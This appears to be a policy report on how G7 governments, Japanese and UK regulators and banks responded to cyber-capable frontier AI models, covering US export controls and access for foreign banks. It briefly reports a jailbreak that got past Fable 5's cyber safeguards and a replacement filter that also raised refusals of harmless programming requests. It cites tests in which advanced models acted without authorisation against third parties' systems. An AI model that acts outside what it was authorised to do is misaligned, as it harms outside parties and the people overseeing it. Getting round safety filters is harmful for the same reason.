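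In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specifics. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. Fable 5 and Mythos are the same underlying model, so officials feared that anyone who got past Fable's safeguards would have Mythos's capabilities.

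Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws, which other companies' public models could also find. It argued that nobody could release a new frontier model if officials applied the same standard to every developer. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

Later that month Anthropic tested several weaker models and reported that they could match what Fable 5 had done. The company had an interest in this result because it wanted Fable 5 back on sale, but its claim was specific enough for the government to check. Officials withdrew the controls less than three weeks after imposing them.

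### What foreign banks stood to lose

In Paris, the finance ministers had talked about sharing information and best practices. That is harder when only one country can test the models.

The effect on banks depends on whose software they run. Suppose Bank A, from the earlier example, is in Frankfurt and uses a file-transfer program made by an American supplier. If the supplier scans the program with Mythos 5 and issues a patch, the patch protects Bank A just as well as it protects a bank in New York. Banks outside the United States can therefore get much of the benefit even when the model isn't available there.

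But Bank A must itself scan the payment ledger that its own programmers wrote thirty years ago, and it needs a capable model to do so. Meanwhile, an attacker who had stolen a copy of the code could examine it with another model without seeking an export licence. On 2 June Anthropic had estimated that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without adequate safeguards. A bank that spends those months waiting for permission loses much of the head start that Glasswing was meant to provide.

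The immediate loss was smaller than the reaction to the order might suggest. Anthropic had not yet given Mythos to any European bank, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). A source had predicted in Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026) that they might get it within days or weeks of late April. Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models, so foreign organisations that already had Mythos Preview could presumably keep it.

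The order did more damage to confidence. A bank may need months to build a model into its software checks, and it will hesitate to start if officials in another country can cut off its access without notice. The French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, said that week that "we cannot rely on the goodwill of certain partners", according to ICTbusiness' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus*.

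### The trusted partners idea

Britain first sought an exemption for itself. *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026) reported that Prime Minister Keir Starmer's office spent several days lobbying Washington. An unnamed source told the Telegraph that Britain had "zero chance" of special treatment, and US officials indicated they were more likely to relax the rules for everyone. Anthropic executives met Commerce Department officials in Washington on 15 June, with Lutnick reportedly joining part of the meeting remotely, but the restrictions stayed in place.

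At the summit's opening dinner that evening, delegates discussed a broader solution with American representatives, mainly Lutnick, in which the United States would let a limited number of "trusted partners" use the most advanced American models despite the ban. This account comes from three unnamed diplomats quoted in Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), a Reuters report. One described the dinner conversations, and another said the partners could be countries or companies. In Reuters' first version of the story, the third said nobody expected a statement on the matter at the summit, and the summit issued none.

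It is not clear who thought of the scheme. The Next Web wrote that representatives of several G7 countries had raised it with Lutnick. The Financial Times, which broke the story, wrote that Lutnick had discussed the proposal with European diplomats, according to a summary by the financial news service Newsquawk. By 17 June Macron was leading talks on the subject with other leaders and AI executives, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026), which relied partly on a diplomat familiar with his thinking.

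Diplomats who wanted access had a reason to brief journalists, because publicity put some pressure on Washington. The White House did not endorse the idea. An official told Reuters only that the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies" and remained committed to addressing the security concerns about Anthropic's model.

Whether the partners were countries or companies would have made a large practical difference. If Germany were the partner, a German bank might qualify automatically, along with thousands of other German firms that no American official had examined. If the partners were companies, the Commerce Department could vet and admit one bank while leaving out another. Vetting individual companies would be safer but much slower, and it would give the US government a say over which foreign banks had the best defences. The diplomats did not describe any criteria,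 and they told The National, an Emirati newspaper, that the conversations were "delicate and evolving".

### The lunch with AI executives

The leaders had planned their lunch with AI executives before the order was issued, but the order gave them an obvious subject. Kirton counts the lunch as only the second formal session between G7 leaders and company heads at a summit, after one with internet executives in Deauville in 2011.

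Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) bases its account of the lunch on interviews and summaries from five people who were there. The discussion lasted more than two hours. Eleven chief executives attended, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Arthur Mensch of the French company Mistral. Trump sat beside Altman and opposite Amodei.

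It was a poor setting for negotiating over the ban. According to G7 Research Group's *List of business leaders* (2026), the organisers also expected the leaders of Qatar, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates and five partner countries. Asked afterwards whether the suspension had come up, Mensch said "it wasn't addressed head-on". The guests talked instead about how far countries depend on each other's supply chains. They also talked a lot about China, which gave the Americans and Europeans something to agree on.

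Macron was the most direct of the Europeans, at least in public. Stargardter reports in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* that he expected progress on access to leading American models in the coming weeks. He argued that wider access was in Washington's interest, because nobody would buy American AI if they feared someone could shut it off at any moment. He also accepted part of the American case, saying that frontier models needed better regulation to keep them away from authoritarian regimes.

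Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, hoped for "intensive co-ordination" with the US government and said the technology's potential should be available to all countries. He added that Europe had some catching up to do.

European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen came closest to the finance ministers' concern. She said that Europe and the United States use each other's technology and that "our financial systems are interconnected", so both had an interest in people and companies using the best models safely. She also praised American efforts to make AI firms release powerful models responsibly, and called for independent bodies to evaluate models before they go on the market.

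The US government revealed little about its position. Trump called the discussion "a great meeting on AI" and said the talks with Anthropic were "going fine". Two people in the room told Politico that he had also talked about the ceasefire with Iran and an uncle who was an engineer at MIT. There is no record that the United States offered access to American models.

The executives were more interested in standards. Altman told the leaders not to "cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine", and proposed an international forum to agree on how to test models. Mensch was wary because American companies could entrench themselves abroad by writing and enforcing the standards. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes a more ambitious joint proposal by the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI for a US-led coalition with binding rules and "structured access"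 to advanced models.

The participants agreed, orally and in general terms, to keep working together on standards, and Macron announced the platform of democracies and the September meeting of ministers for that purpose. They discussed access but reached no agreement on it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, concluded that "nothing conclusive" had come out of the meeting. The growth statement adopted the same day asked for discussion, information sharing and dialogue, none of which requires a government to let foreign banks use a model.

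### Should foreign defenders have the models?

Governments that want wider access for defenders argue that a weak bank abroad is a danger at home, because an American bank waiting for a payment from it suffers too, whatever model the American bank used to scan its own code. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, made this point in July when he said that no country "can seal itself off" from systems that cross borders. In an open letter, more than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals also asked Washington to lift the controls and called for a new process for assessing AI risk, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

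A restriction may also fail to keep the capability scarce. The German Marshall Fund's analysis cites reports that the best Chinese models fall well short of Mythos 5 but can do most of what Fable 5 does. RUSI's commentary says that countries that cannot rely on American models have more reason to build on Chinese ones, many of which anyone can download. The United States would then lose customers and influence without making attackers much weaker.

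The case for restricting access is better than the clumsy order of 12 June made it seem. Each additional organisation with Mythos 5 is another place where a spy could steal a password or bribe an employee. A bank has thousands of staff and contractors, and an intruder who gained access to its account could use the model against someone else's software. Wider access also means that more people know about unrepaired flaws.

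Officials also had grounds to doubt the safeguards, and a cautious official could have wanted more time. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level capabilities. It released Fable 5 seven days later. The company says that it and outside testers spent thousands of hours trying to break the new safeguards and found no method that broadly defeated them, but that perfect protection is probably impossible.

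These arguments support careful vetting much better than a ban by nationality, which put the Japanese finance ministry in the same category as Russian military intelligence. RUSI's commentary accepts that there are good reasons to give users different levels of access, but objects that outsiders cannot see who sets the levels or on what criteria, and that users who are denied access cannot appeal. The 2 June executive order even uses a classified threshold to determine which models the government wants to see first.

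Large banks are a relatively easy case for access. There are few of them, supervisors already inspect their security, and they have old, private code that nobody else can scan for them. If JPMorganChase could use Mythos safely in April, a bank of similar size in Paris or Tokyo could probably have done so after the same checks. Access would not have solved everything. A bank still has to install its patches, and analysts writing for RUSI worry that attention to frontier models distracts from basics such as login controls and resistance to phishing.

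### How the controls ended

On 26 June, nine days after the summit, the phrase "trusted partners" reappeared in an official letter with a different meaning. Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that safeguards were now sufficient for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). The headline of Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* indicates that these partners were American.

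Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. He wrote in a post, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, that exporting them no longer required a licence. The change applied to all countries, as the officials who turned Britain down had predicted.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that in the meantime the company trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also leads to more refusals of harmless programming requests. The company promised to give the US government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, to tell officials quickly about serious misuse, and to take part in the new clearinghouse.

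All of these promises were to the US government, so they widened the knowledge gap between the United States and the rest of the G7. Anthropic listed the US Treasury among the departments it had worked with over the previous ten weeks. That work may have included the "protocols" that Bessent had described to Katayama in May.

The table shows who could use the two models at each stage.

| Date | Mythos 5 in the US | Mythos 5 elsewhere | Fable 5 |
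|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | A few Glasswing partners | Not stated | On general sale |
| 12 June | Off | Off | Off |
| 26 June | Approved for selected companies and agencies | Off | Off |
| 1 July | Restored for selected organisations | Waiting, while Anthropic talked to the US government | On general sale worldwide |
| Mid-July | Expansion continuing | Rollout begun | On general sale worldwide |

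Everyone quickly regained access to Fable 5, but its safeguards block much of the security work banks wanted to do. They wanted Mythos 5, and the end of the licence requirement did not guarantee them access to it. Anthropic still coordinated with the US government before giving the model to more partners, in the US or abroad. The Commerce Department also kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*.

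### Who got access afterwards

Two weeks after the controls ended, Britain's big banks were still waiting for access to Mythos. Harriet Rees, whom the British finance ministry had appointed to advise on AI in finance, told Seers in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* that only a very small number of banks in Britain had the model, mainly the local operations of American lenders. The head of one of the country's largest banks had said the week before that big British lenders had no timeline for getting it. Anthropic told Reuters that it had begun giving Mythos 5 to organisations outside the United States, but did not name them.

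Japan seems to have done better through its bilateral deal. According to Aesop Academy (2026), Katayama said on 22 May that the country's three largest banks would have Mythos within two weeks. This fits her announcement on 2 June that some Japanese financial institutions would join Glasswing. The timing suggests they were to receive Mythos Preview, which the order did not cover.

The European Union's position was less clear. According to the German Marshall Fund's analysis, the EU negotiated access to Mythos 5 for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, in early June. But at the start of July a Commission spokesperson told Axios that the EU was still looking forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic on getting Mythos through Glasswing, so it evidently did not have the model yet. The spokesperson said the EU was using OpenAI's rival model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in the meantime.

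So the order did not end Anthropic's planned expansion to 150 organisations, though it somewhat delayed access to the newer model. It is unclear how many of those organisations, or how many European banks, had Mythos 5 by December. The vetting programme Anthropic was running by October gave security professionals another way to apply for its later models.

In mid-July, Bitter was still calling the trusted partners scheme a "reported" initiative. The German Marshall Fund's analysis, published after the controls had ended, found that the allies had no shared framework for controlling critical technologies and proposed a transatlantic working group on frontier AI to settle such disputes. Foreign organisations continued to get Mythos through Anthropic, which chose them in coordination with the US government.

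## What did national authorities do on their own?

Japan's regulators set out specific measures, which the G7 texts lack. On 22 May, three days after the Paris communiqué, they asked financial firms to take nine steps against an expected surge in newly found software flaws, and suggested about a month for the work. A week earlier, Britain's finance ministry and regulators had published a shorter statement reminding firms to prepare under existing rules. Both documents came from work that began before the Paris meeting. Katayama said G7 discussions had informed Japan's response, but neither document mentions the G7.

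### Japan's first meeting and the working group

On 24 April Katayama met Ueda, the heads of Japan's three largest banks (MUFG, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho) and the chief executive of Japan Exchange Group, which runs the Tokyo Stock Exchange. Each company also sent a senior cybersecurity executive, according to the participant list in the Financial Services Agency's newsletter article *「AI脅威に対する金融分野のサイバーセキュリティ対策強化に関する官民連携会議」の開催* (2026).

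Katayama pointed to that month's G7, G20 and IMF meetings and described AI-driven attacks as "a threat that is already upon us". According to the transcript from Japan's FSA, she argued that an attack on one bank can quickly upset markets and damage confidence, while attacks on manufacturers and logistics firms had not done so. The bankers said a single bank could learn only a limited amount about attackers with these new capabilities, and they welcomed a joint forum.

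She proposed a working group, which she called a Japanese version of Project Glasswing, and everyone accepted. Unlike Glasswing, which gives its members access to a model, the Japanese group offered only meetings. She set no target date because a model more capable than Mythos might appear at any time. When asked whether Japan would restrict such AI, she said nobody had decided and that it might not be possible.

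The group first met on 14 May. The Financial Services Agency (FSA)'s *Working Group under the “Public-Private Coordination Meeting on Strengthening Cybersecurity Measures”* (2026) lists twelve technology companies as members. They include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, along with Fujitsu, Hitachi, NTT Data and other firms that supply Japanese banks with software and services. Associations represented regional banks, credit cooperatives, insurers and brokers, whose members have smaller security teams than the megabanks. A month later, the leaders at Evian asked finance ministers to talk to financial institutions and technology companies. Japan's working group had already brought the two together, although the FSA keeps the details of the discussions confidential.

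### The infrastructure package of 18 May

The week before the Paris meeting, Japan's Prime Minister Takaichi told ministers to prepare cybersecurity measures quickly. On 18 May, the day the meeting opened, senior officials adopted Project YATA-Shield, a package for critical infrastructure operators in 15 sectors, including finance, telecommunications and medicine, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Strengthen Cyber Defense for Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

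Japan's government gave itself several tasks, such as analysing threat information for operators, training specialists and working with foreign governments and AI developers. It wanted finance to go first and other sectors to follow, according to the summary in the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起*. It also asked software vendors to use capable AI to find flaws before releasing products, and to supply patches early for products already in use.

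Officials sent the operators a separate alert, published as the National Cybersecurity Office's *AI 性能の高度化を踏まえたサイバーセキュリティ対策の強化について* (2026). They asked operators to assume attackers would have capable AI, recheck known flaws they had not yet patched, and rank new ones by the harm they could do. They also recommended settling in advance who decides on an urgent patch, since the decision affects the whole business.

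The alert drew on advice from the UK's AI Security Institute that regular updates, access controls and logging still matter. It also drew on advice from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that an operator should be able to cut its outside connections, keep its service running, and repair damaged systems while still isolated. This second approach suits a power station better than a bank, because an isolated bank can still look after its own records but can't pay other banks.

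The alert has no deadline, but ministries said they would check whether operators were carrying out the basic measures. That is more follow-up than the G7 finance ministers or leaders promised on AI.

### Nine steps in about a month

The request of 22 May is the most detailed of these measures. Four senior FSA officials and an executive director of the Bank of Japan signed the Japanese original, the Financial Services Agency's *「フロンティア AIによる脅威変化を踏まえた金融機関等の短期的な対応」に係る要請について* (2026). The agency also published it in English, as the Financial Services Agency's *Request Regarding “Short-Term Measures for Financial Institutions* (2026). The two institutions expected many flaws to surface within a short time, followed by many patches, and asked each firm to do the following:

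1. Put the chief executive in charge, because the work needs money and staff from outside the IT department.
2. Choose which services and systems to protect first, starting with those that outsiders can reach, such as internet banking.
3. Check what software those systems contain, close unnecessary network connections, remove spare administrator accounts, and replace products that no longer receive patches.
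4. Consider moving staff from other IT teams to patching.
5. Check that maintenance contracts cover urgent patching at night and on holidays, and that vendors have enough people to serve many clients at once.
6. Rank flaws by the danger to the firm's own systems, without relying only on standard severity scores, and consider testing patches less.
7. Where a quick patch is impossible, block the traffic that would exploit the flaw, and make it harder for an intruder to move from one system to another.
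8. Decide in advance when to shut down a service deliberately.
9. Share lessons with other firms, for example through Financials ISAC Japan, an industry group for exchanging information about threats.

If Bank A, from the earlier example, had followed these steps, it would have known on the first evening that it used the flawed file-transfer program, and it would have had someone on call to patch it. If it needed time to test the patch, it could have blocked the attack traffic in the meantime. The regulators warned that this blocking, called a virtual patch, protects only the network route where the firm installs it and may fail against a modified exploit.

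The advice on testing is the boldest part because it accepts some risk of outages. The FSA and the Bank of Japan told firms to weigh the risk of a failed update against the risk of an attack on an unpatched system. They also told chief executives that shorter tests may cause more system failures. A head of IT can now point to that passage if a hurried patch halts cash machines for an hour.

On 18 June, the day after the Evian summit ended, the chair of Japan's banking lobby said lenders might have to suspend cash machines and online banking if AI models became a serious threat, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan bank lobby warns of potential service disruptions due to AI-enabled cyberattacks* (2026).

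The nine steps do well on the five questions used for the G7 promises. The regulators specified who should act and what they should do, and gave a rough date, about 22 June. Firms were to use their own budgets and staff. The steps are weak on reporting, because the regulators did not ask firms to confirm that they had finished. The document builds on the FSA's existing cybersecurity guidelines and is formally a request, though few banks would ignore a letter from their supervisor and their central bank.

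Japan took exactly four weeks to get from the first meeting to this request, about as long as the CEG had between Paris and Evian. The comparison slightly favors Japan, since the FSA needed only the Bank of Japan's signature and the CEG needs the consent of every G7 member. But the content can't have been too sensitive to publish, and the CEG could have used much of it as a first draft of the best practices that ministers and leaders wanted.

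### Automated patching

On 24 June Katayama met Hiroshi Lockheimer, an executive at Google's parent company, Alphabet, to discuss CodeMender, an AI tool that finds software flaws, writes patches and automates the repair. According to the transcript from Japan's FSA, the three megabanks could use it from that day, about five weeks before Alphabet planned to release it worldwide. Katayama said OpenAI's product was already available to them. She expected Mythos, then suspended because of the US order, to return soon.

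Such a tool would help Bank A more with its own payment ledger than with the file-transfer program, because customers usually can't change a supplier's code. The bank would still have to test each patch.

A bank may have to show its source code to an outside company to use any of these tools. Katayama said sending code abroad had been a major concern in the financial sector. Alphabet has data centres in Japan, and she said its terms rule out storing customer data or using it for training. She found this "somewhat reassuring".

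She also thought Japan was moving about as quickly as the United States, while Europe "still appears to be hesitating". But she said she did not know what instructions the US government had given its banks, so her comparison was largely an impression.

### From requests to standards

On 31 July Japan began to turn its requests into more permanent measures. The government's cybersecurity headquarters, which the prime minister chairs, adopted unified standards for 16 critical sectors, according to *サイバーセキュリティ戦略本部、「重要インフラのサイバーセキュリティ対策のための統一基準」等を決定*, by the lawyers Shimizu and Ishikawa (2026). They write that protection had varied between sectors and companies, and that the earlier plan had not named individual operators.

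The unified standards apply mainly to government bodies. Each ministry identifies the operators it is responsible for and draws up a plan about once a year. Ministries and industry associations then write the safety standards that the operators follow. The safety standards must cover governance, suppliers, vulnerabilities and recovery, as well as attacks that AI makes faster or larger. Shimizu and Ishikawa expected the unified standards to take effect in October, after a public consultation.

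The Japanese government also adopted a policy that day to help public bodies and infrastructure operators detect attacks early, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Adopts Cybersecurity Policy for Early Threat Detection*. The Financial Services Agency returned to the subject on 9 October with *現下の情勢を踏まえたサイバーセキュリティ対策の強化と各種取引申込等における対応について* (2026), a notice on strengthening cybersecurity in the current situation.

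### Britain's joint statement

On 15 May, three days before the Paris meeting, the British Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms behave, issued a joint statement on frontier AI. They wrote that current models can already do more than a skilled practitioner, and do it faster and more cheaply. They expected firms that had neglected basic security to become "progressively more exposed".

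The authorities listed what they thought firms should be doing:

- **Governance:** boards should understand the risk well enough to set direction, and should take it into account when deciding whether to replace systems that vendors no longer support. Firms should also consider whether they have the right insurance.
- **Vulnerabilities:** firms should be able to rank and fix flaws faster, more often and in larger numbers, with automation where it makes sense.
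- **Suppliers:** firms should know which outside applications, code libraries and services they depend on, including open-source software, and be ready to repair many flaws that others report to them.
- **Protection:** firms should limit what an attacker's model could reach, and consider defences that use AI to keep up with its speed.
- **Recovery:** firms should be able to restore services quickly, and should read the advice on cyber resilience that British regulators published in October 2025.

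A footnote states that the authorities did not intend to introduce new expectations. This makes the statement less novel, but it still has force because the operational resilience rules behind it already apply. A supervisor who finds that a bank has neglected urgent patches can intervene without a new AI rule.

The British statement has no deadline and is less practical than the Japanese request. The British authorities told firms to fix flaws faster "while mitigating the operational risks from doing so", but banks would already like to do both. The Japanese regulators suggested cutting some of the tests when a bank can't manage both.

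Britain checked on progress later in the year, when the FCA reviewed a number of firms and warned that frontier models may expose weaknesses in their existing arrangements, according to Linklaters' *UK FCA tells firms to prepare for vulnerability wave*. The FCA shared its observations so that other firms could learn from them.

### The United States, the European Union and Canada

The US Treasury began issuing guidance for financial firms before Mythos. In February 2026 it announced six resources from the Artificial Intelligence Executive Oversight Group, a body of officials and companies that grew out of the White House's July 2025 AI plan. Nextgov's *New Treasury initiative targets improved cyber risk management for AI tools* (2026) describes them as support for cybersecurity and risk management in the AI systems the financial sector uses. That is a different problem from an attacker using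 AI to break into a bank's ordinary software.

After Mythos appeared, the best-known American steps went through other channels. Bessent and Powell spoke to the heads of big banks in April, the Treasury worked on its "protocols" with AI developers, and the June executive order provided for a clearinghouse for software flaws. These steps may well have helped American banks more than a guidance document could have, because the US government can deal directly with the companies that build the models. They are also harder for outsiders to judge, as Katayama's remark in June shows.

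In the EU, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), chaired by the president of the European Central Bank, looks for dangers to the financial system as a whole. Its report *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (July 2026) noted that there was little data on how these models perform in the real world, but that the available evidence consistently indicated that they can find many flaws, a significant share of them serious. The policy options it discussed were meant to apply to any current frontier model, whoever makes it.

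The ESRB can issue warnings and recommendations but can't give orders to banks. The EU's binding rules are in the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. It requires financial firms to manage technology risks, test their systems and report major incidents. The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, could therefore press them to patch faster without waiting for a new law.

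Canada had also started early. In October 2025 its finance department, central bank and bank regulator held a workshop on the broader subject of AI and financial stability with the Global Risk Institute, a Toronto research body. More than 50 senior people from government, industry and universities discussed dependence on outside suppliers, market swings driven by AI, and job losses. They agreed that AI could make firms' operations more fragile. Several thought the greatest long-term risk might be failing to innovate quickly enough.

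### How the measures compare

| Measure | Legal force | Addressed to | Deadline | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian workshop | None | Officials, industry and academics | None | October 2025, before Mythos |
| US Treasury resources | Voluntary help | Financial firms | Not stated | February 2026, before Mythos |
| Japanese public-private meeting | None; led to a working group | Megabanks and the stock exchange | None | 24 April, before Paris |
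| UK joint statement | Restates existing messages; no new expectations | Regulated firms and market infrastructure | None | 15 May, three days before Paris |
| Japanese infrastructure alert | Request, with checks by ministries | Operators in 15 sectors | None | 18 May, as the Paris meeting opened |
| Japanese nine-step request | Request based on existing guidelines | Financial firms | About one month | 22 May, between Paris and Evian |
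| ESRB report | Not binding | Policymakers | Not stated | July, after Evian |
| Japanese unified standards | Direct ministries, which help set sector standards | Ministries and, through them, operators in 16 sectors | Expected in force in October | 31 July, after Evian |

The nine-step request is the only measure in the table that appeared between the Paris meeting and the Evian summit, and it is the one most likely to have resulted from the pledge. On the day the regulators issued it, Katayama said she had reported on the matter to the prime minister "based on discussions held at the G7 and in other meetings", according to the transcript from Japan's FSA. She had also cited the G7 in April, before the pledge.

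The G7 meetings probably helped her persuade bankers and colleagues that the threat was real. The meetings are much less likely to have shaped the nine steps, because the working group had started on its response by 14 May, before the Paris meeting. The letter traces the steps to that group and the April meeting. Japanese officials openly borrowed from British and American agencies, so useful advice was already passing between G7 countries without a communiqué.

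### What one country cannot do

Unlike the G7, national regulators can tell banks what to do. But the IMF's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (2026) points out that incidents can spread rapidly through shared infrastructure and common service providers. The IMF recommends that each country bring its government and private sector together, though many of the suppliers they depend on are abroad.

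The Japanese regulators told banks to check that their vendors have enough staff for a surge in patches. Suppose the company behind the file-transfer program has 60 engineers who can help customers install an urgent patch, and each of its forty client banks needs three of them for the same weekend. Any one bank that checks will find that 60 is enough. If eight of the banks are Japanese, the FSA can add up their needs and get 24, which is also within the company's capacity. But all forty banks need 120, so half will have to wait. No national regulator can see this shortage from its own figures, and each will want its own banks served first.

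A regulator also has limited power over a supplier in another country. The FSA can tell a Japanese bank to read its contract, but it can't order an American company to write a patch sooner. DORA goes further by letting EU authorities inspect the technology suppliers, including foreign ones, that matter most to Europe's financial firms. But these inspections don't determine whose systems a supplier repairs first in a later emergency.

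During an attack on several countries at once, banks that shut down services in one country could cause problems in another. Japanese banks now have to decide when they would deliberately shut down a service. If a megabank does so at 10 a.m. in Tokyo, a bank in Frankfurt, where it is still the middle of the night, may be counting on its payment. If three megabanks did so on the same morning, each following its own sensible rules, European central banks might have to deal with a cash shortage before they knew the cause. The CEG's 2025 framework offers a common way to reconnect afterwards, but each bank sets its own criteria for disconnecting. The FSB has urged firms and technology providers to prepare for disruption at several firms at once, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*.

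Confidentiality also limits how far warnings spread. The Japanese working group has good reason to keep its discussions private, but if its members learn that attackers are targeting a certain payment program, a supervisor in London won't automatically find out. Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft belong to the group and also serve banks elsewhere, so they could pass on a warning if they were given permission.

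## What came of the leaders' requests after the summit?

In Bangkok on 15 October, the G7 finance ministers and central bank governors discussed AI again, as the leaders had asked. They also went beyond the leaders' requests by approving joint exercises against AI-driven attacks. There has been less visible progress on the other AI requests. Neither the CEG's end-of-July list of recent publications nor the press reports from Bangkok mention a paper on frontier models. The digital ministers considered creating a new group to connect the G7's separate tracks, but did not do so.

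| Request at Evian | Addressed to | What followed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discuss AI further, including in finance | Finance ministers and central bank governors | Discussion in Bangkok, 15 October | Done, in the narrowest sense |
| Share information and identify best practices | CEG | No known paper on frontier models | Without public result by mid-October |
| More dialogue between cybersecurity agencies and other institutions | Agencies and "relevant institutions" | Digital ministers considered a group to link the tracks | Under way, but only as an idea |
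| Continue preparing for quantum technology | G7 governments | Call to action on new encryption, 3 September | Under way |

### Which flaws should banks fix first?

Two weeks after Evian, Katayama described a more specific task than any in the leaders' text. In an interview reported in Jiji Press' *Japan’s Katayama Says G7 to Discuss AI Defense Standards* (2026), she said financial institutions "need to decide the order of priority for fixing their systems" because advanced models might find more flaws than anyone could repair. The G7 would discuss criteria for setting that order. She suggested that banks identify critical areas in advance, such as measures against deposit outflows and money laundering.

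Japanese regulators had already told banks to rank flaws by the danger to their own systems, and the cybersecurity agencies had given similar advice in May. International criteria would be most useful when banks in several countries compete for the same help. In the earlier example, the supplier of the file-transfer program had 60 engineers, and each of its 40 client banks needed three of them on the same weekend. Without agreed criteria, the supplier would probably start with its largest customers or whoever called first.

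Suppose the G7 had agreed to first help banks whose failure would stop other banks' payments, and six of the forty fit that description. Those six would need 18 engineers, leaving 42 to help 14 more banks. As before, 20 banks would have to block the attack traffic and wait, but a delay at any of them would do less damage to the other banks.

Such criteria are hard to agree on because every government would want its own banks near the top. They are also awkward to publish, because the order would show attackers which flaws were likely to stay open longest. The G7 might therefore do this work in private. In the reported interview, Katayama gave no date for the criteria and did not name the group that would write them. The result she announced in October was about exercises, not the criteria.

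By July, though, Japan's Financial Services Agency was considering using advanced AI models in drills at financial institutions, and she thought the financial industry might hold them before other industries did. She also hoped to act as a bridge between the United States and Europe at the G7 finance meetings, and said both should cooperate with Japan in case attackers exploited future Chinese models.

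### Bailey's letter to the G20

The most prominent warning of the summer came from outside the G7. In *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, Bailey (2026) warned the G20 about frontier AI and the danger of a disorderly fall in markets. The FSB published the letter on 31 August, as the ministers and governors gathered in Asheville, North Carolina.

Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, reported that Bailey had called this risk the most immediate concern facing the global financial system. In the Financial Stability Board's summary (2026), however, the phrase comes in a paragraph on frontier models, after a longer passage on the war, government debt, private credit and borrowing to buy shares. Bailey was probably ranking cyber risk first among the dangers of frontier AI, not above everything else that worries central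 bankers.

He argues that firms run greater operational risks if they can't keep up with faster patching, and that trouble at one supplier can reach many firms at once because the financial system depends on what Bailey called "highly concentrated third-party service providers". Martin notes that in cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute, advanced models had acted without authorisation against third parties' systems. Banks may therefore need to prepare for incidents that no human attacker intended.

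Bailey wanted firms to be able to restore critical systems and data from "bare metal", as ABA Banking Journal (2026) quotes him. This means rebuilding a system on empty machines, because an intruder may have hidden something in the software already there. Suppose attackers corrupt Bank A's payment ledger on a Wednesday:

1. Bank A wipes its servers or brings in new ones.
2. It reinstalls the operating system, the database and the payment software from copies that the intruder could not reach.
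3. It loads the last backup of the ledger that it trusts, which dates from Sunday night.
4. It reconstructs the missing payments from the records of Bank B and its other counterparties, and checks that the totals agree.
5. It shows the other banks that its systems are clean, and reconnects.

The second step may take much longer if the software supplier is also under attack, and the fourth may fail if Bank B has lost its own records. Bailey's advice on recovery therefore belongs with his other two recommendations, that firms prepare for disruption at several companies at once and that their common suppliers become more resilient.

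Martin compares the letter with a worst case in Britain's National Risk Register, the government's published list of serious threats. In that scenario, attackers overwrite data on the hard drives of financial infrastructure, and restoring the systems could take years. Large numbers of customers might then withdraw their money because they no longer trust their account balances.

Bailey also asked governments to support the safe release and deployment of advanced models as a priority, since many countries have no safeguards for this. This recommendation goes well beyond the Evian paragraph. It was also the one his readers were least able to carry out themselves, because finance ministers and central bank governors do not usually regulate AI developers. The FSB does not regulate them either, and promised only to look at what it could do "within its mandate and expertise". Among other things,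 it was examining how financial firms can safely use frontier models for defence, which Yong's paper for the Bank for International Settlements had also presented as part of the answer.

The G20 ministers and governors were more positive about AI. They supported investment in it and highlighted its potential to improve cyber resilience, according to CADE's *G20 supports digital innovation while calling for stronger safeguards* (2026). They also stressed the need to manage financial and sector-specific risks, though their warning was much milder than the one in Bailey's letter.

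### How much had attacks increased?

When Bailey's letter came out, there was still little evidence of harm. Martin wrote on 1 September that companies such as Microsoft were issuing more patches, but that nobody had yet seen widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws.

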